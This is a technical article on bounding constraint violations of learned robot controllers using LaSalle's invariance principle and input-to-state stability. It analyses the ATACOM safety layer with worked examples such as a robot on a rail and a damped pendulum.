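# Bounding constraint violations of learned robot controllers under disturbances with LaSalle's principle and input-to-state stability

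## Safe sets, disturbances and the two stability theorems

A learned robot controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands and gets its behaviour from training instead of hand-written rules. Such controllers manage tasks that engineers struggle to program, but training alone does not guarantee where the robot may end up. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, partly solves this problem. If engineers add a suitable correction around the controller, or its training meets suitable conditions, a theorem limits how far the robot can go past its safety limits when something pushes it or when the model of its motion is wrong. Most of these limits come from two results: LaSalle's invariance principle, from 1960, which applies to systems without disturbances, and input-to-state stability (ISS), which the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced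 in 1989 for systems with them.

### A robot and a wall

Take a robot on a straight rail, with a wall at position 1 (in metres). The robot's position is its *state* x, the list of numbers that fixes its future motion for any given commands. The controller chooses the *control* u, in this case a speed, so the model of the motion is x' = u, where x' stands for the rate of change of x. Most robots have a longer state, made up of joint angles and joint speeds, and a richer law of motion:

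x' = f(x) + G(x)u

The term f(x) is the motion when the control is zero, and the matrix G(x) describes how the control acts. Such a system is called *control-affine* because u enters linearly, however complicated f and G are. On the rail, f is 0 and G is 1.

The wall imposes the constraint k(x) = x − 1 ≤ 0. The *safe set* consists of the states in which every constraint holds, so on the rail it is the half-line x ≤ 1. The *constraint violation* is max(0, k(x)), which is zero on the safe side and 0.05 when the robot stands five centimetres too far. (The wall had better be padded, or a painted line, for that number to make sense.)

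Suppose now that a learned policy proposes a speed u_p, and that a fixed rule passes the proposal on only up to a cap:

u = min(u_p, λ(1 − x)), with λ > 0

With λ = 2 per second, a robot ten centimetres from the wall may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second. The cap is zero at the wall and negative beyond it, so a robot past the wall has to back away. A trajectory (the path of the state over time) that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, whatever action the policy outputs. This property is called *forward invariance*.

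The argument depends on the model but not on how the policy was trained. If the rail slopes or the wheels slip, the real motion is x' = u + d. The *disturbance* d is any difference between the modelled and the real motion, whether from an outside push or model error, and its size never exceeds ω. If the policy keeps pressing towards the wall while d stays at ω, the robot comes to rest where λ(1 − x) + ω = 0, or x = 1 + ω/λ. For λ = 2 and ω = 0.1 metres per second, that is five centimetres past the wall. The safe set is no longer forward invariant, but the violation has a limit proportional to the disturbance. Finding this limit takes one line of algebra for the rail, but nobody can solve a robot arm's equations of motion by hand, so the two theorems are used in place of a solution.

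### LaSalle's principle

Both theorems rest on an idea that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. A *Lyapunov function* V(x) is a non-negative function of the state that does not increase along trajectories. Mechanical energy in a system with friction is the standard example. We can check the condition without solving the equations of motion, because the chain rule gives V' as the gradient of V times the right-hand side of those equations, and we only need to show that V' is never positive. For the undisturbed robot on the rail, V = ½ max(0, x − 1)² works, since the speed cap gives V' ≤ −2λV.

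Lyapunov's theorem on convergence to a resting point needs V' to be strictly negative everywhere else, and ordinary machines fail that test. Consider a damped pendulum with angle θ and angular speed ν, where θ' = ν and ν' = −(g/l) sin θ − cν. Here g is gravity, l the length and c > 0 the friction. Its energy, up to a constant factor, is

V = ½ν² + (g/l)(1 − cos θ)

and differentiation gives V' = −cν². This is zero whenever ν is zero, which happens at the end of every swing, where the pendulum stops for an instant and then falls back. Lyapunov's theorem yields no convergence, although everyone knows that the pendulum comes to rest.

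In its usual form, LaSalle's principle requires time-invariant dynamics x' = f(x), so that the same state always leads to the same motion. It also requires a compact (closed and bounded) set Ω that is forward invariant ("positively invariant" in the older literature), and a continuously differentiable function V with V' ≤ 0 throughout Ω. Let E be the part of Ω where V' = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set inside E, meaning the union of all trajectories that remain in E for all past and future time. Then every trajectory that starts in Ω approaches M.

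The proof begins with V, which never increases along a trajectory in Ω and is bounded below, so it converges to some value. The trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily close to certain states, called its limit points, and V equals that value at each of them. In a time-invariant system, a trajectory that starts at a limit point passes only through limit points, so V is constant along it and V' is zero. That trajectory therefore lies in E, and hence in M.

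For the pendulum, E is the set of states with ν = 0. A trajectory that stays in E has a constant angle and zero acceleration, so sin θ = 0 and the pendulum either hangs straight down or balances upright. Suppose Ω contains the states around the hanging position whose energy is below some level less than 2g/l, the energy of the upright position. Then M contains only the hanging rest state, and every trajectory that starts in Ω converges to it.

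LaSalle (1968), in *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, states the theorem more generally. V need not be positive, and V' may have either sign as long as the sign does not change. The conclusion is then weaker, since a trajectory either approaches M or goes to infinity. The compact set Ω rules out the second case. For safety, the useful choice is a V that measures how much the constraints are violated, so that M lies in the safe set. The convergence proof for ATACOM, a safety layer for learned policies, takes this approach.

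LaSalle's principle doesn't tell us how quickly a system converges. With V = ½x², it shows that x' = −x and x' = −x³ both approach zero. Starting from 1, the first system comes within 0.01 of zero after about 4.6 time units and the second after about 5,000. A robot that returned to its safe set as slowly as the second system would satisfy the theorem but do little to protect people nearby.

LaSalle's principle can also fail when a system is not time-invariant, as a counterexample of LaSalle's shows. The equation x'' + (2 + e^t)x' + x = 0 describes a spring with friction that grows exponentially. Its energy never increases, and its speed always tends to zero. If the friction were constant, the spring would return to its natural length, x = 0. But x(t) = 1 + e^(−t) also solves the equation, and this solution tends to 1 because the growing friction keeps the spring from returning to zero. An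 upper limit on the friction restores convergence to zero. A system under a changing disturbance is also time-varying, as is one whose policy tracks a moving target, so LaSalle's guarantee does not automatically apply to either.

The principle has two origins. In 1952 the Soviet mathematicians Barbashin and Krasovskii published a theorem on stability in the large that allowed V' to be zero away from the resting point, provided that no complete trajectory other than the resting point stays where V' is zero. LaSalle (1960) derived the general form using limit sets in *Some extensions of Liapunov's second method*, and published a book with Solomon Lefschetz in 1961. *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory* credits these two works with extending Lyapunov's basic theorem on asymptotic stability.

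### Input-to-state stability and the ultimate bound

A guarantee for a disturbed robot must account for both the effect of a bad initial state, which should fade, and the effect of the disturbance, which may persist. ISS describes these effects with two kinds of comparison function. A *class K* function γ(s), such as 3s or s² for s ≥ 0, is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. If it also grows without limit, it belongs to class K∞. A *class KL* function β(s, t), such as 5s·e^(−2t), is of class K in s for each fixed t and decreases to zero as t grows for each fixed s.

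Let x' = f(x, d) have a resting point at x = 0 when d = 0. The system is *input-to-state stable* if there are a β of class KL and a γ of class K such that, for every starting state and every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup |d|) for all t ≥ 0

The left side is the distance from the target at time t. The β term depends on the starting distance and decays over time, though it allows an overshoot because β(s, 0) may be larger than s. The γ term, the *gain*, depends only on the largest disturbance so far and does not decay. With d = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary global asymptotic stability. With |d| ≤ ω, only γ(ω) remains as t grows, which gives an *ultimate bound*, a distance within which the trajectory eventually stays. The definition is strong mainly because the same β and γ must work for all starting points and all disturbances.

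Some authors use the maximum of the two terms instead of their sum. Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, point out that the sum lies between the maximum and twice the maximum, so both versions define the same class of systems. The numerical gains can still differ, so anyone who wants a bound in centimetres should check which version a paper uses.

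In practice β and γ come from a Lyapunov function that may rise, but only as fast as the disturbance permits. Suppose that

V' ≤ −aV + b|d|²

with positive constants a and b, and that |d| ≤ ω. The comparison argument takes three steps. First, multiply by e^(at) and collect terms, which gives (e^(at)V)' ≤ bω²e^(at). Next, integrate from 0 to t. Finally, divide by e^(at):

V(t) ≤ e^(−at)V(0) + (bω²/a)(1 − e^(−at))

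Skjetne (2004), in *Set-stability for nonlinear systems*, proves a version of this lemma in which the coefficients may vary with time. To get back from V to the distance r from the target, suppose that c₁r² ≤ V ≤ c₂r². Taking square roots yields

r(t) ≤ √(c₂/c₁)·e^(−at/2)·r(0) + ω√(b/(a·c₁))

This is an ISS estimate with every constant visible, and its last term is the ultimate bound.

We can use the robot on the rail as a check. Let r = max(0, x − 1) and V = ½r². Past the wall, the speed cap gives V' ≤ −λr² + r|d|. Since r|d| is at most (λ/2)r² + |d|²/(2λ), we get V' ≤ −λV + |d|²/(2λ). So a = λ, b = 1/(2λ) and c₁ = ½, and the ultimate bound is ω/λ, which matches the resting point found earlier. The bound on the final distance is therefore tight, but the argument understates the speed of return, giving a decay rate of λ/2 when the true rate is λ. A larger λ shrinks the violation, but it also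 lets the robot approach faster and brake later, and a real motor may not be able to stop it in time.

The special form of the inequality is not very restrictive. Dashkovskiy and colleagues report that any system with an ISS-Lyapunov function also has one that satisfies V' ≤ −V + θ(|d|), where the class K function θ replaces b|d|². The classical theory poses a greater difficulty for safety work because it is concerned with whether gains exist rather than with their exact values, as Sontag explains in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*. A robot can be ISS with an ultimate bound of a millimetre or a kilometre, so a safety claim needs the constants as well.

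Sontag recounts in *Nonlinear systems, Lyapunov stability, and Input to State Stability* that Lyapunov's theory had no standard way of treating external inputs for nearly a century. The 1989 definition of input-to-state stability (ISS) filled that gap. In 1995 Sontag and Yuan Wang proved that a system is ISS exactly when it has an ISS-Lyapunov function, so a search for one can in principle succeed for any ISS system. A year later they showed that ISS is equivalent to stability without disturbance plus an ultimate bound on the state of the form γ(sup |d|).

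### Stability without a disturbance does not suffice

One might hope that a controller which works well undisturbed would at worst degrade gently. For linear systems this is true: undisturbed stability already implies ISS, with a gain proportional to the disturbance. For nonlinear systems it is false. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, uses the scalar example

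x' = −x + (x² + 1)d

With d = 0 this is x' = −x, and the state converges to zero exponentially from anywhere. With d = 1 it becomes x' = x² − x + 1, which equals (x − ½)² + ¾. The right-hand side is at least ¾ everywhere and grows like x² for large x. The solution is a tangent curve that, starting from x = 0, reaches infinity at time 4π/(3√3), about 2.4, so no γ(1) can bound the state.

A disturbance that tends to zero can also make the state grow without bound. In Sontag's example, the disturbance is d(t) = 1/√(2t + 2), and one solution is x(t) = √(2t + 2).

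The example arises in practice when an engineer takes the unstable system x' = x + (x² + 1)u, cancels the nonlinearity with u = −2x/(x² + 1), and forgets that the motor will not execute u exactly. Sontag subtracts a further x from the control, which turns the closed loop into x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d. The cubic term outweighs the disturbance at large x, so the system is ISS. Under the constant disturbance d = 1, it settles near 0.57. The general theorem, from the 1989 paper, is that if some smooth feedback stabilises a control-affine system, then another feedback makes it ISS with respect to errors in the control.

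A disturbance can drive a stable system to infinity even without the factor x² + 1, which amplifies the disturbance as the state grows. In *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, Teel and Hespanha construct globally exponentially stable systems in which the disturbance is simply added to the motion and the right-hand side grows no faster than linearly. Arbitrarily small, exponentially decaying disturbances still drive these systems to infinity.

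In other cases the outcome depends on the starting state. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give the system x' = −3x + (1 + 2x²)d, whose state escapes to infinity after about 0.4 time units when d = 1 and x starts at 2. With the same d, the state settles at ½ if it starts anywhere below 1. Tests that start every trial near the target would therefore miss the escape.

Robots also show this behaviour. Sontag discusses an arm that rotates while its hand slides in and out, under the textbook proportional-derivative controller, which pulls each joint towards a reference and damps its speed. Certain bounded references cause a "nonlinear resonance" and unbounded motion, so the arm is not ISS. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Constrained Input-to-State Stability of Nonlinear Systems*, proved that the arm still obeys an ISS-type bound as long as the input stays below a threshold. In their simulation,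 the motion stayed bounded under a reference angle of up to 1.2, always in the direction of the spin, whereas earlier work had found unbounded motion with the same signal scaled to 3. Many practical guarantees hold only below such a threshold, which should then be stated along with the gain.

LaSalle's principle handles the damped pendulum in a few lines without disturbance, but even this system is harder to analyze under disturbance because it has a second, upright resting point. Angeli and Praly's joint paper answered an open problem about the pendulum's robustness that one of them had posed at a meeting in Oberwolfach in 2009.

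### Distance to a set instead of a point

Safety rarely asks a robot to converge to one state. It asks the robot to stay in a region and leaves it free to work there. The theory adapts with one substitution: in place of |x|, the distance to a point, put |x|_A, the distance from x to the nearest point of a closed set A. Skjetne defines ISS with respect to A by

|x(t)|_A ≤ β(|x(0)|_A, t) + γ(sup |d|)

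where A has to be forward invariant when d = 0. Let A be the safe set. A robot that starts inside has |x(0)|_A = 0, so the β term vanishes at all times and the robot never strays further than γ(ω). If it starts outside, it returns to within that margin, at a pace that β specifies. And if the disturbance fades to zero, so does the distance.

The result is a distance in the space of states, while the violation is a value of k. If k changes by at most L per unit of distance, the violation is at most L·γ(ω). On the rail, L is 1 and the distance and the violation are equal. They differ for a limit on a gripper's height as a function of seven joint angles, and the guarantee must then include L.

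Unlike points, safe sets are often unbounded, so a robot can go to infinity in finite time without leaving one. On the rail, a policy that proposes u_p = −x² from x = −1 stays under the speed cap but sends the robot to minus infinity in one time unit, while the robot's distance to the safe set stays zero. Skjetne therefore adds to the ISS theorem the condition that a state can go to infinity in finite time only if its distance to A does too. Any real limit on motor speed rules out the escape on the rail, but a proof has to include that limit.

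A designer may also want forward invariance alone, without requiring states outside the set to return to it. Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel, in *Lyapunov-like Descriptions of Strong Forward Invariance for Differential Inclusions*, characterise this property by functions that may increase outside the set if they do so slowly enough. Control barrier functions belong to the same family. They describe the safe set by h = −k ≥ 0 and limit how fast h may fall. Input-to-state safety is their counterpart to ISS.

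### Two places for the learned part

A learned policy can be placed behind a fixed safety layer, as it was on the rail. The policy outputs a proposed command, and the layer applies a rule that an engineer has analysed to determine what reaches the motors. The proof holds for any proposed command, so retraining the policy, or replacing it with a worse one, does not change the bound. The proof does require that the layer have an adequate model and that the motors be able to carry out the corrected command.

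The learned part may instead belong to the model or the controller itself, with its error as the disturbance. Suppose a network predicts wheel slip and the controller subtracts the prediction. The disturbance d is then the true slip minus the predicted slip. This reading suits the theory well, because Sontag lists estimation errors among the inputs that ISS is meant for, and Dashkovskiy and colleagues let the perturbation represent unmodelled dynamics. It also covers an imitation policy, where the disturbance is the difference between the policy's action and the expert's, although comparing the two resulting paths requires a stronger property, incremental ISS.

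Treating the network's error as a disturbance can make the argument circular. The error depends on the state, and engineers can justify the bound |d| ≤ ω only in the region D that their data cover. The ISS estimate uses this bound to show that the robot stays near the safe set, but the bound is justified only while the robot stays in D. Engineers can resolve this by checking that every state the estimate allows, including during the transient, lies strictly inside D. The robot then cannot leave D, because the bound holds up to the moment of leaving, and the estimate keeps the robot strictly inside D as long as the bound holds.

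The system can still converge if the prediction error shrinks enough near the target. Sontag and Wang's 1995 work also shows that every ISS system has a stability margin ρ, such that the system converges under any perturbation no larger than ρ(|x|). But ρ(0) = 0, so the prediction would have to be perfect at the target. Trained networks seldom are, so some violation usually remains. If the network on the rail cuts the unexplained slip from 0.1 to 0.02 metres per second, the bound falls from five centimetres to one. This requires the lower figure to hold in the first centimetre past the wall too, where a careful engineer will have collected the least data.

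## Convergence to the safe set without disturbances, proved by LaSalle's principle

The speed cap on the rail handles one wall and one motor. A robot arm has to respect its joint limits, keep its hand above the table and perhaps avoid a person, all at once, and each motor affects several of these constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024; published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025) describes a safety layer for such cases, ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold). The layer is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying actions, often random ones, and collecting rewards. Early in training most proposed actions are bad, so the layer has to turn any proposed action into a command that respects the constraints. Barrier-function filters usually do this by solving an optimisation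 problem at every step, whereas ATACOM needs only a few matrix operations.

### From inequalities to a surface

Suppose the robot has K constraints, stacked into a vector k(x) ≤ 0. For each constraint the method adds a *slack variable* μᵢ ≥ 0 and replaces the inequality with the equation kᵢ(x) + μᵢ = 0. A robot 30 centimetres short of a wall has k = −0.3, so its slack is 0.3. The *constraint residual*

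c(x, μ) = k(x) + μ

measures how far a pair (x, μ) is from satisfying the equations. The pairs with c = 0 form the *constraint manifold*, a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the original state. Each of its points corresponds to a safe state, because μ ≥ 0 forces k ≤ 0. Away from the surface, kᵢ is never larger than cᵢ, so a limit on |c| also limits the violation of every constraint.

The slack needs a law of motion of its own. Liu and colleagues choose

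μᵢ' = αᵢ(μᵢ)u_μᵢ

where αᵢ is a class K function and u_μᵢ is a virtual control that the layer computes along with the motor commands. Since α(0) = 0, the slack slows down as it approaches zero. If α(μ) ≤ Lμ and the virtual control never falls below −m, then μ(t) ≥ μ(0)e^(−Lmt), so a slack that starts positive stays positive at all finite times. On the constraint manifold this means that a robot starting strictly inside the safe set never quite touches the boundary.

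### The control law

For the control-affine model x' = f(x) + G(x)u, the chain rule gives the rate of change of the residual:

c' = ψ + J_u(u, u_μ)

Here (u, u_μ) stacks the motor commands on top of the virtual controls. The *constraint drift* ψ = J_k f is the rate at which the constraint values change when the motor commands are zero, where J_k is the matrix of constraint gradients. The matrix J_u = [J_kG  A(μ)] describes how the motor commands and virtual controls change c, and A(μ) is diagonal with entries αᵢ(μᵢ). To keep the system on the constraint manifold, the layer has to make c' zero.

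If the policy proposes an action u_p, the layer outputs

(u, u_μ) = −J_u†ψ − λJ_u†c + B u_p, with λ > 0

The pseudoinverse J_u† gives the smallest control that has a desired effect on c. The *drift-compensation term* −J_u†ψ cancels the drift. The *contraction term* −λJ_u†c pulls the pair (x, μ) back to the manifold and is zero on it. In the *tangential term* B u_p, the columns of B span the control directions that leave c unchanged, so J_uB = 0. When J_u has full row rank, there are as many of these directions as motors. The policy therefore keeps the same number of actions, but each action now moves (x, μ) along the manifold.

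Standard numerical routines for B can return very different bases at neighbouring states, and the same action would then produce a very different control input. Liu and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm by Rheinboldt that rotates the basis as close as possible to the original control axes.

### How an action fades near the boundary

The smallest example is the constraint x ≤ 0 for a robot whose speed is its control, x' = u. Then J_u = [1  α(μ)], and the tangential direction, with its sign chosen to match the motor's, is (α, −1)/√(1 + α²). Inside the safe set μ = −x, the drift and contraction terms are zero, and the motor receives

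u = u_p · α(μ)/√(1 + α(μ)²)

The factor is close to 1 far from the boundary and 0 at the boundary. Liu and colleagues compare a linear choice, α(μ) = βμ, with an exponential one, α(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1. Under each choice, the following share of the proposed speed reaches the motor:

| Distance to the boundary | Linear, β = 3 | Exponential, β = 3 | Exponential, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.949 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
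| 10 cm | 0.287 | 0.330 | 0.864 |
| 1 cm | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.105 |

A steep α leaves the policy more freedom, but it makes the commands change abruptly near the boundary. The control loop must then run faster, and J_u becomes harder to handle numerically.

The factor also slows the robot when it backs away from the boundary. With β = 3, a robot one centimetre from the boundary that tries to back away at 1 metre per second moves at only 3 centimetres per second. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove this side effect in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Before correcting an action, their variant of the layer checks whether the action would raise or lower each constraint value and switches off the constraints whose value would fall. They state that the variant keeps the original guarantees under a perfect model, because it changes the layer's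 behaviour only for safe actions.

That argument works for a single constraint, but with several it can fail at a sharp corner. Suppose the constraints are x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ − 2x₁ ≤ 0, and the robot is at the corner (0, 0) with proposed velocity (1, 1). This velocity lowers x₂ − 2x₁, so the layer ignores that constraint. The constraint x₁ ≤ 0 stays active and removes the first component of the velocity. The remaining velocity, (0, 1), raises x₂ − 2x₁ and takes the robot out of the safe set. When constraints meet at narrow angles, the variant therefore needs a check on the corrected action as well as the proposed one.

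### The proof

The proof uses the function V = ½|c|², which is zero on the constraint manifold and positive elsewhere. Write P = J_uJ_u† for the projection of a vector onto the changes in c that the controls can produce. Inserting the control law into the formula for c' gives

c' = (ψ − Pψ) − λPc

The policy's action has dropped out, because J_uB = 0. If the controls are able to cancel the drift, then Pψ = ψ and the bracket is zero. It follows that

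V' = −λcᵀPc = −λ|Pc|² ≤ 0

An excellent action and a terrible one therefore give the same V'.

Forward invariance follows without LaSalle's principle. A robot that starts on the constraint manifold has V = 0, and V cannot increase or become negative, so the robot stays on the manifold.

The return from a violation does not need LaSalle's principle either, as long as J_u has full row rank. The controls can then change c in every direction, P is the identity, and c' = −λc, so the residual shrinks as c(t) = e^(−λt)c(0). With λ = 2 per second, a residual of five centimetres falls to one centimetre in about 0.8 seconds. This result gives a rate of convergence, which the theorem of Liu and colleagues does not.

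The proof applies LaSalle's principle to the compact set Ω of pairs (x, μ) with V ≤ η. Since V never increases, Ω is forward invariant. The derivative V' is zero exactly when Pc = 0, or equivalently when J_uᵀc = 0. If the only such pairs in Ω are those on the constraint manifold, then every trajectory that starts in Ω approaches the manifold.

LaSalle's principle adds to the proof only where J_u loses rank, which requires at least one slack to be zero, since positive slacks make A(μ) invertible. Consider a robot in the plane that controls its own velocity, with the constraints 1 − x₁ ≤ 0 and 1 + x₁x₂ + x₂³ ≤ 0. At the origin, both left-hand sides equal 1, so the robot violates both constraints. The gradient of the second constraint is zero there, so no velocity reduces its value to first order. With both slacks at zero, V' is therefore −λ, whereas full rank would give −2λ. The contraction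 term still moves the robot towards larger x₁, where the gradient is no longer zero and the second violation can also shrink. No exponential formula for c holds through the origin, but V' is negative there, which is enough for LaSalle's argument.

Near such states, though, the pseudoinverse in the exact control law grows without limit as J_u approaches a loss of rank, then jumps when the loss occurs. Liu and colleagues state LaSalle's principle for a locally Lipschitz system, which rules out such jumps. In practice, their algorithm avoids the problem by setting μᵢ at every step to −kᵢ or a small tolerance, whichever is larger, instead of integrating the slack over time. All slacks are then positive, so J_u keeps its full rank and the pseudoinverse stays bounded. However, the motors no longer carry out the whole correction, because part of it goes into virtual controls that the next step discards.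 The theorem therefore describes the algorithm only up to an error that depends on the tolerance.

### States from which the robot does not return

The condition J_uᵀc = 0 can also hold away from the constraint manifold. Liu and colleagues collect such states in a *singular set*, and their example is the constraint

k(x) = 1 − x² ≤ 0

for a robot with x' = u. The constraint forbids the interval between −1 and 1. At x = 0 with zero slack the residual is 1, but the derivative of k is −2x = 0, so the contraction term vanishes. The robot stands exactly halfway between the two safe regions, and the layer has no reason to prefer either direction. If the policy proposes no movement, the robot stays there. Any other proposal dislodges it, and the contraction term then takes over.

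Here the theorem holds only in a *region of contraction*, V ≤ η, with η small enough to exclude the singular state. Liu and colleagues give V(0, 0) = 1 and conclude that any η between 0 and 1 works. But their definition V = ½|c|² gives V(0, 0) = ½, because c = 1 there. The correct range is therefore 0 < η < ½, and a region with η = 0.8 would contain the singular state, from which the robot fails to return. Because k is less than 1 at every position except x = 0, every other forbidden position, with zero slack, still lies in some admissible region.

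Even when the robot starts inside the region, the commanded speed can be higher than it can reach. With zero slack, the contraction term requires a speed of λ(1 − x²)/(2|x|). For λ = 2 per second and x in metres, that is 1.5 metres per second at x = 0.5 and about 100 metres per second at x = 0.01.

The opposite constraint, x² − 1 ≤ 0, also has a singular state at x = 0 with zero slack, but this one is harmless because the position is in the middle of the safe set and only the slack is wrong. An algorithm that computes the slack from the position would set it to 1.

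With several constraints, the paper's definition of the singular set is too narrow. It requires all slacks to be zero, whereas J_uᵀc = 0 only requires each constraint to have either zero slack or zero residual. For example, with the constraints 1 − x² ≤ 0 and x ≤ 5, the robot is stuck at x = 0 with slacks 0 and 5, exactly as before. The residuals there are 1 and 0, and V = ½. The definition excludes this state because one slack is 5. It includes only a state near x = 1.48 with both slacks at zero, where V is about 6.9. An engineer who followed the definition could therefore choose η = 6 and obtain a region that contains the stuck state, so the theorem as printed is false in this case. Removing the zero-slack requirement from the definition corrects the theorem.

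### Randomly sampled actions

A robot whose policy samples its actions at random is not a time-invariant system, so LaSalle's principle in its usual form does not apply to it. This does not matter where J_u has full row rank, because c' = −λc does not depend on the action, and so c(t) = e^(−λt)c(0) holds for any sequence of actions. Only recovery through states where J_u has lower rank requires a stronger theorem.

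Liu and colleagues treat the robot as a *switched system*, which switches between several laws of motion. Each sampled action defines one law, which applies until the policy draws the next action. Meanwhile, the layer continuously adjusts the motor command as the state changes. (Real layers adjust it only at intervals, and the resulting error counts as a disturbance.) Liu and colleagues then apply a theorem from Bacciotti and Mazzi's *An invariance principle for nonlinear switched systems* (2005), which extends LaSalle's principle to switched systems.

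The theorem requires a single function V that does not increase under any of the laws, and a *dwell time*, which is a fixed minimum interval between switches. Without a dwell time, a system could switch so fast that each law is active only at moments when it leaves V unchanged. A robot that draws a new action 50 times a second meets this condition with a dwell time of 0.02 seconds. In ATACOM this problem hardly arises, because V' is the same function of the state for every action.

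The theorem's other conditions fit less well, and it does not cover the case that Liu and colleagues cite it for. Valentino, Oliveira and colleagues restate it with all its hypotheses in *An Extension of the Invariance Principle for Switched Nonlinear Systems*. The theorem covers finitely many laws of motion that all have a resting point at the origin, and it requires V to be positive everywhere else. A policy that chooses joint speeds from a continuous range has infinitely many possible laws, which share no resting point, and V is zero on an entire surface. Liu and colleagues also number the actions from 1 to N, which describes a run of N steps, but a statement about t → ∞ concerns a run that never ends.

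Later theorems relax these conditions. Mancilla-Aguilar and García, in *An Extension of LaSalle's Invariance Principle for Switched Systems*, keep the finite family of laws but replace the minimum interval between switches with an average one, which permits occasional bursts of fast switching. Mancilla-Aguilar and García (2009), in *Invariance Principles for Switched Systems with Restrictions*, allow any compact set of laws, such as a closed, bounded range of actions, so a policy with bounded outputs qualifies. They also derive the two theorems of Bacciotti and Mazzi. Their main invariance result does not require the laws to share a resting point, but it does require the motion to depend continuously on the state and the action, which the exact control law guarantees only where the rank of J_u is constant.

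Dwell time is not needed either. In *A Corollary for Nonsmooth Systems*, Fischer, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2012) consider systems whose dynamics may vary over time and be discontinuous in the state. They show that if V' ≤ −W(x) for some continuous W ≥ 0, then W(x(t)) tends to zero. This follows because the integral of W over time cannot exceed the initial value of V, and a uniformly continuous function with a finite integral must tend to zero. For ATACOM, W can be proportional to |J_uᵀc|², as long as J_u and the commands stay bounded. Fischer and colleagues also assume that V is zero only at a point, but they use this only to keep the trajectory bounded, which a compact state space also ensures.

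*Invariance-like Results for Nonautonomous Switched Systems* (Kamalapurkar, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to switching among countably many laws, again without requiring a dwell time. This is enough here because a run draws one action per step, so even an endless run uses only countably many laws. Liu and colleagues' claim about random policies therefore holds when the commands stay bounded and the region excludes every singular state, but it needs a different theorem from the one they cite.

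### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the functions f and G are known exactly and that the constraints have continuous gradients. Liu and colleagues consider the second assumption mild, because smooth functions, including neural networks, can approximate most constraints that robots need. The safe set must also be nonempty, and the state space must be compact and forward invariant, so the state cannot escape to infinity, as it could on the rail.

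A stronger assumption is that when several constraints are *active*, meaning that the robot is exactly at their limits, their gradients are linearly independent after being mapped to the motor inputs. The number of active constraints therefore cannot exceed the number of independent controls. An arm with seven motors and 21 constraints can satisfy this as long as it never reaches more than seven of the limits at once, but a wheeled robot that moves freely in the plane violates it when wedged between three obstacles. Magliano and colleagues point out that the layer has to cancel the drift fully only at the boundary, because further inside a change in the slack can absorb it.

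The motors must also be able to execute the computed command. The pseudoinverse does not account for speed or torque limits, and linear independence does not guarantee a solution within them. If the motor cuts off part of a command, J_uB = 0 no longer removes the policy's action from V', and the proof fails. Liu and colleagues rely on the design of the constraints to keep commands within motor limits, and they call constructing such constraints an open problem.

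Some constraints depend on things the robot does not control, such as the position z of a person. The person's movement then adds a term J_z z' to the drift, where J_z is the gradient of the constraints with respect to z. The layer can cancel this term if it has the person's velocity or a good estimate of it. However, cancelling all drift would make the robot follow a person who walks away, because the layer would act to keep the distance constant. Liu and colleagues therefore compensate only for positive drift, which pushes the robot towards a limit. This *drift clipping* changes the proof slightly, because negative drift can now make the residual negative and so raise V = ½|c|², even though the robot is getting safer. With full row rank, the argument still works if max(0, cᵢ) replaces cᵢ in V.

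### Robots controlled by acceleration

Most robot motors produce forces, so the control sets the acceleration, x'' = u, and the state includes the velocity. A limit on position then violates the assumption of linearly independent gradients. The constraint k(x) does not depend on velocity, and acceleration directly changes only the velocity, so J_kG = 0 and the layer has no immediate influence on the constraint. A robot that reaches the position limit at full speed will therefore cross it whatever the motor does.

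Liu and colleagues borrow the remedy from high-order barrier functions. They replace k(x) ≤ 0 with a constraint on position and velocity together:

k*(x, x') = ζ(k(x)) + J_k x' ≤ 0

where ζ is an increasing function with ζ(0) = 0. Since J_k x' is the rate of change of k, the new constraint requires k' ≤ −ζ(k), so k may rise only slowly when it is close to zero. A robot that starts with k ≤ 0 and maintains k* ≤ 0 never exceeds the original limit. The acceleration does affect k*, so J_u has the same form as before and the theorem applies to k*.

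For the wall at position 1, with ζ(k) = 2k, the new constraint is x' ≤ 2(1 − x). This is the speed cap from the rail, which the acceleration now has to maintain. The safe set becomes smaller, because a robot half a metre from the wall already violates k* if it moves at 1.5 metres per second. The motor must also be able to slow the robot at 2 metres per second squared when it follows the cap at 1 metre per second. With ζ(k) = k, half that braking is enough at the same speed, but the robot must slow to 1 metre per second one metre from the wall instead of half a metre.

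## The largest violation under bounded disturbances

The convergence proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as its model predicts. In practice joints stick, floors slope and people bump into robots. Liu and colleagues therefore add a disturbance to the model,

x' = f(x) + G(x)u + d, with |d| ≤ ω

and keep ATACOM's control law unchanged. They prove that the residual c = k(x) + μ still shrinks, but only down to a limit proportional to ω/λ, where λ is the gain of the contraction term.

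### From the disturbance to the bound

The disturbance moves the state but not the slack, which exists only in the robot's software. It therefore changes the constraint values at the rate J_k d, and this is the only new term in the formula for c'. Where J_u has full row rank,

c' = −λc + J_k d

The policy's action drops out as before, so random or changing actions cause no extra difficulty. With V = ½|c|²,

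V' = −λ|c|² + cᵀJ_k d ≤ −λ|c|² + |c||J_k|ω

Let g be an upper limit on |J_k|, the largest factor by which the constraint gradients can magnify a small displacement. Then V decreases whenever |c| is above gω/λ. Solving the linear equation for c also gives the transient:

|c(t)| ≤ e^(−λt)|c(0)| + (gω/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The ultimate bound is gω/λ. A robot that starts on the constraint manifold always stays within this bound, and so does the violation of each constraint, because kᵢ is never larger than cᵢ. On the rail, with x' = u + d, g = 1, ω = 0.1 metres per second and λ = 10 per second, the bound is 1 centimetre.

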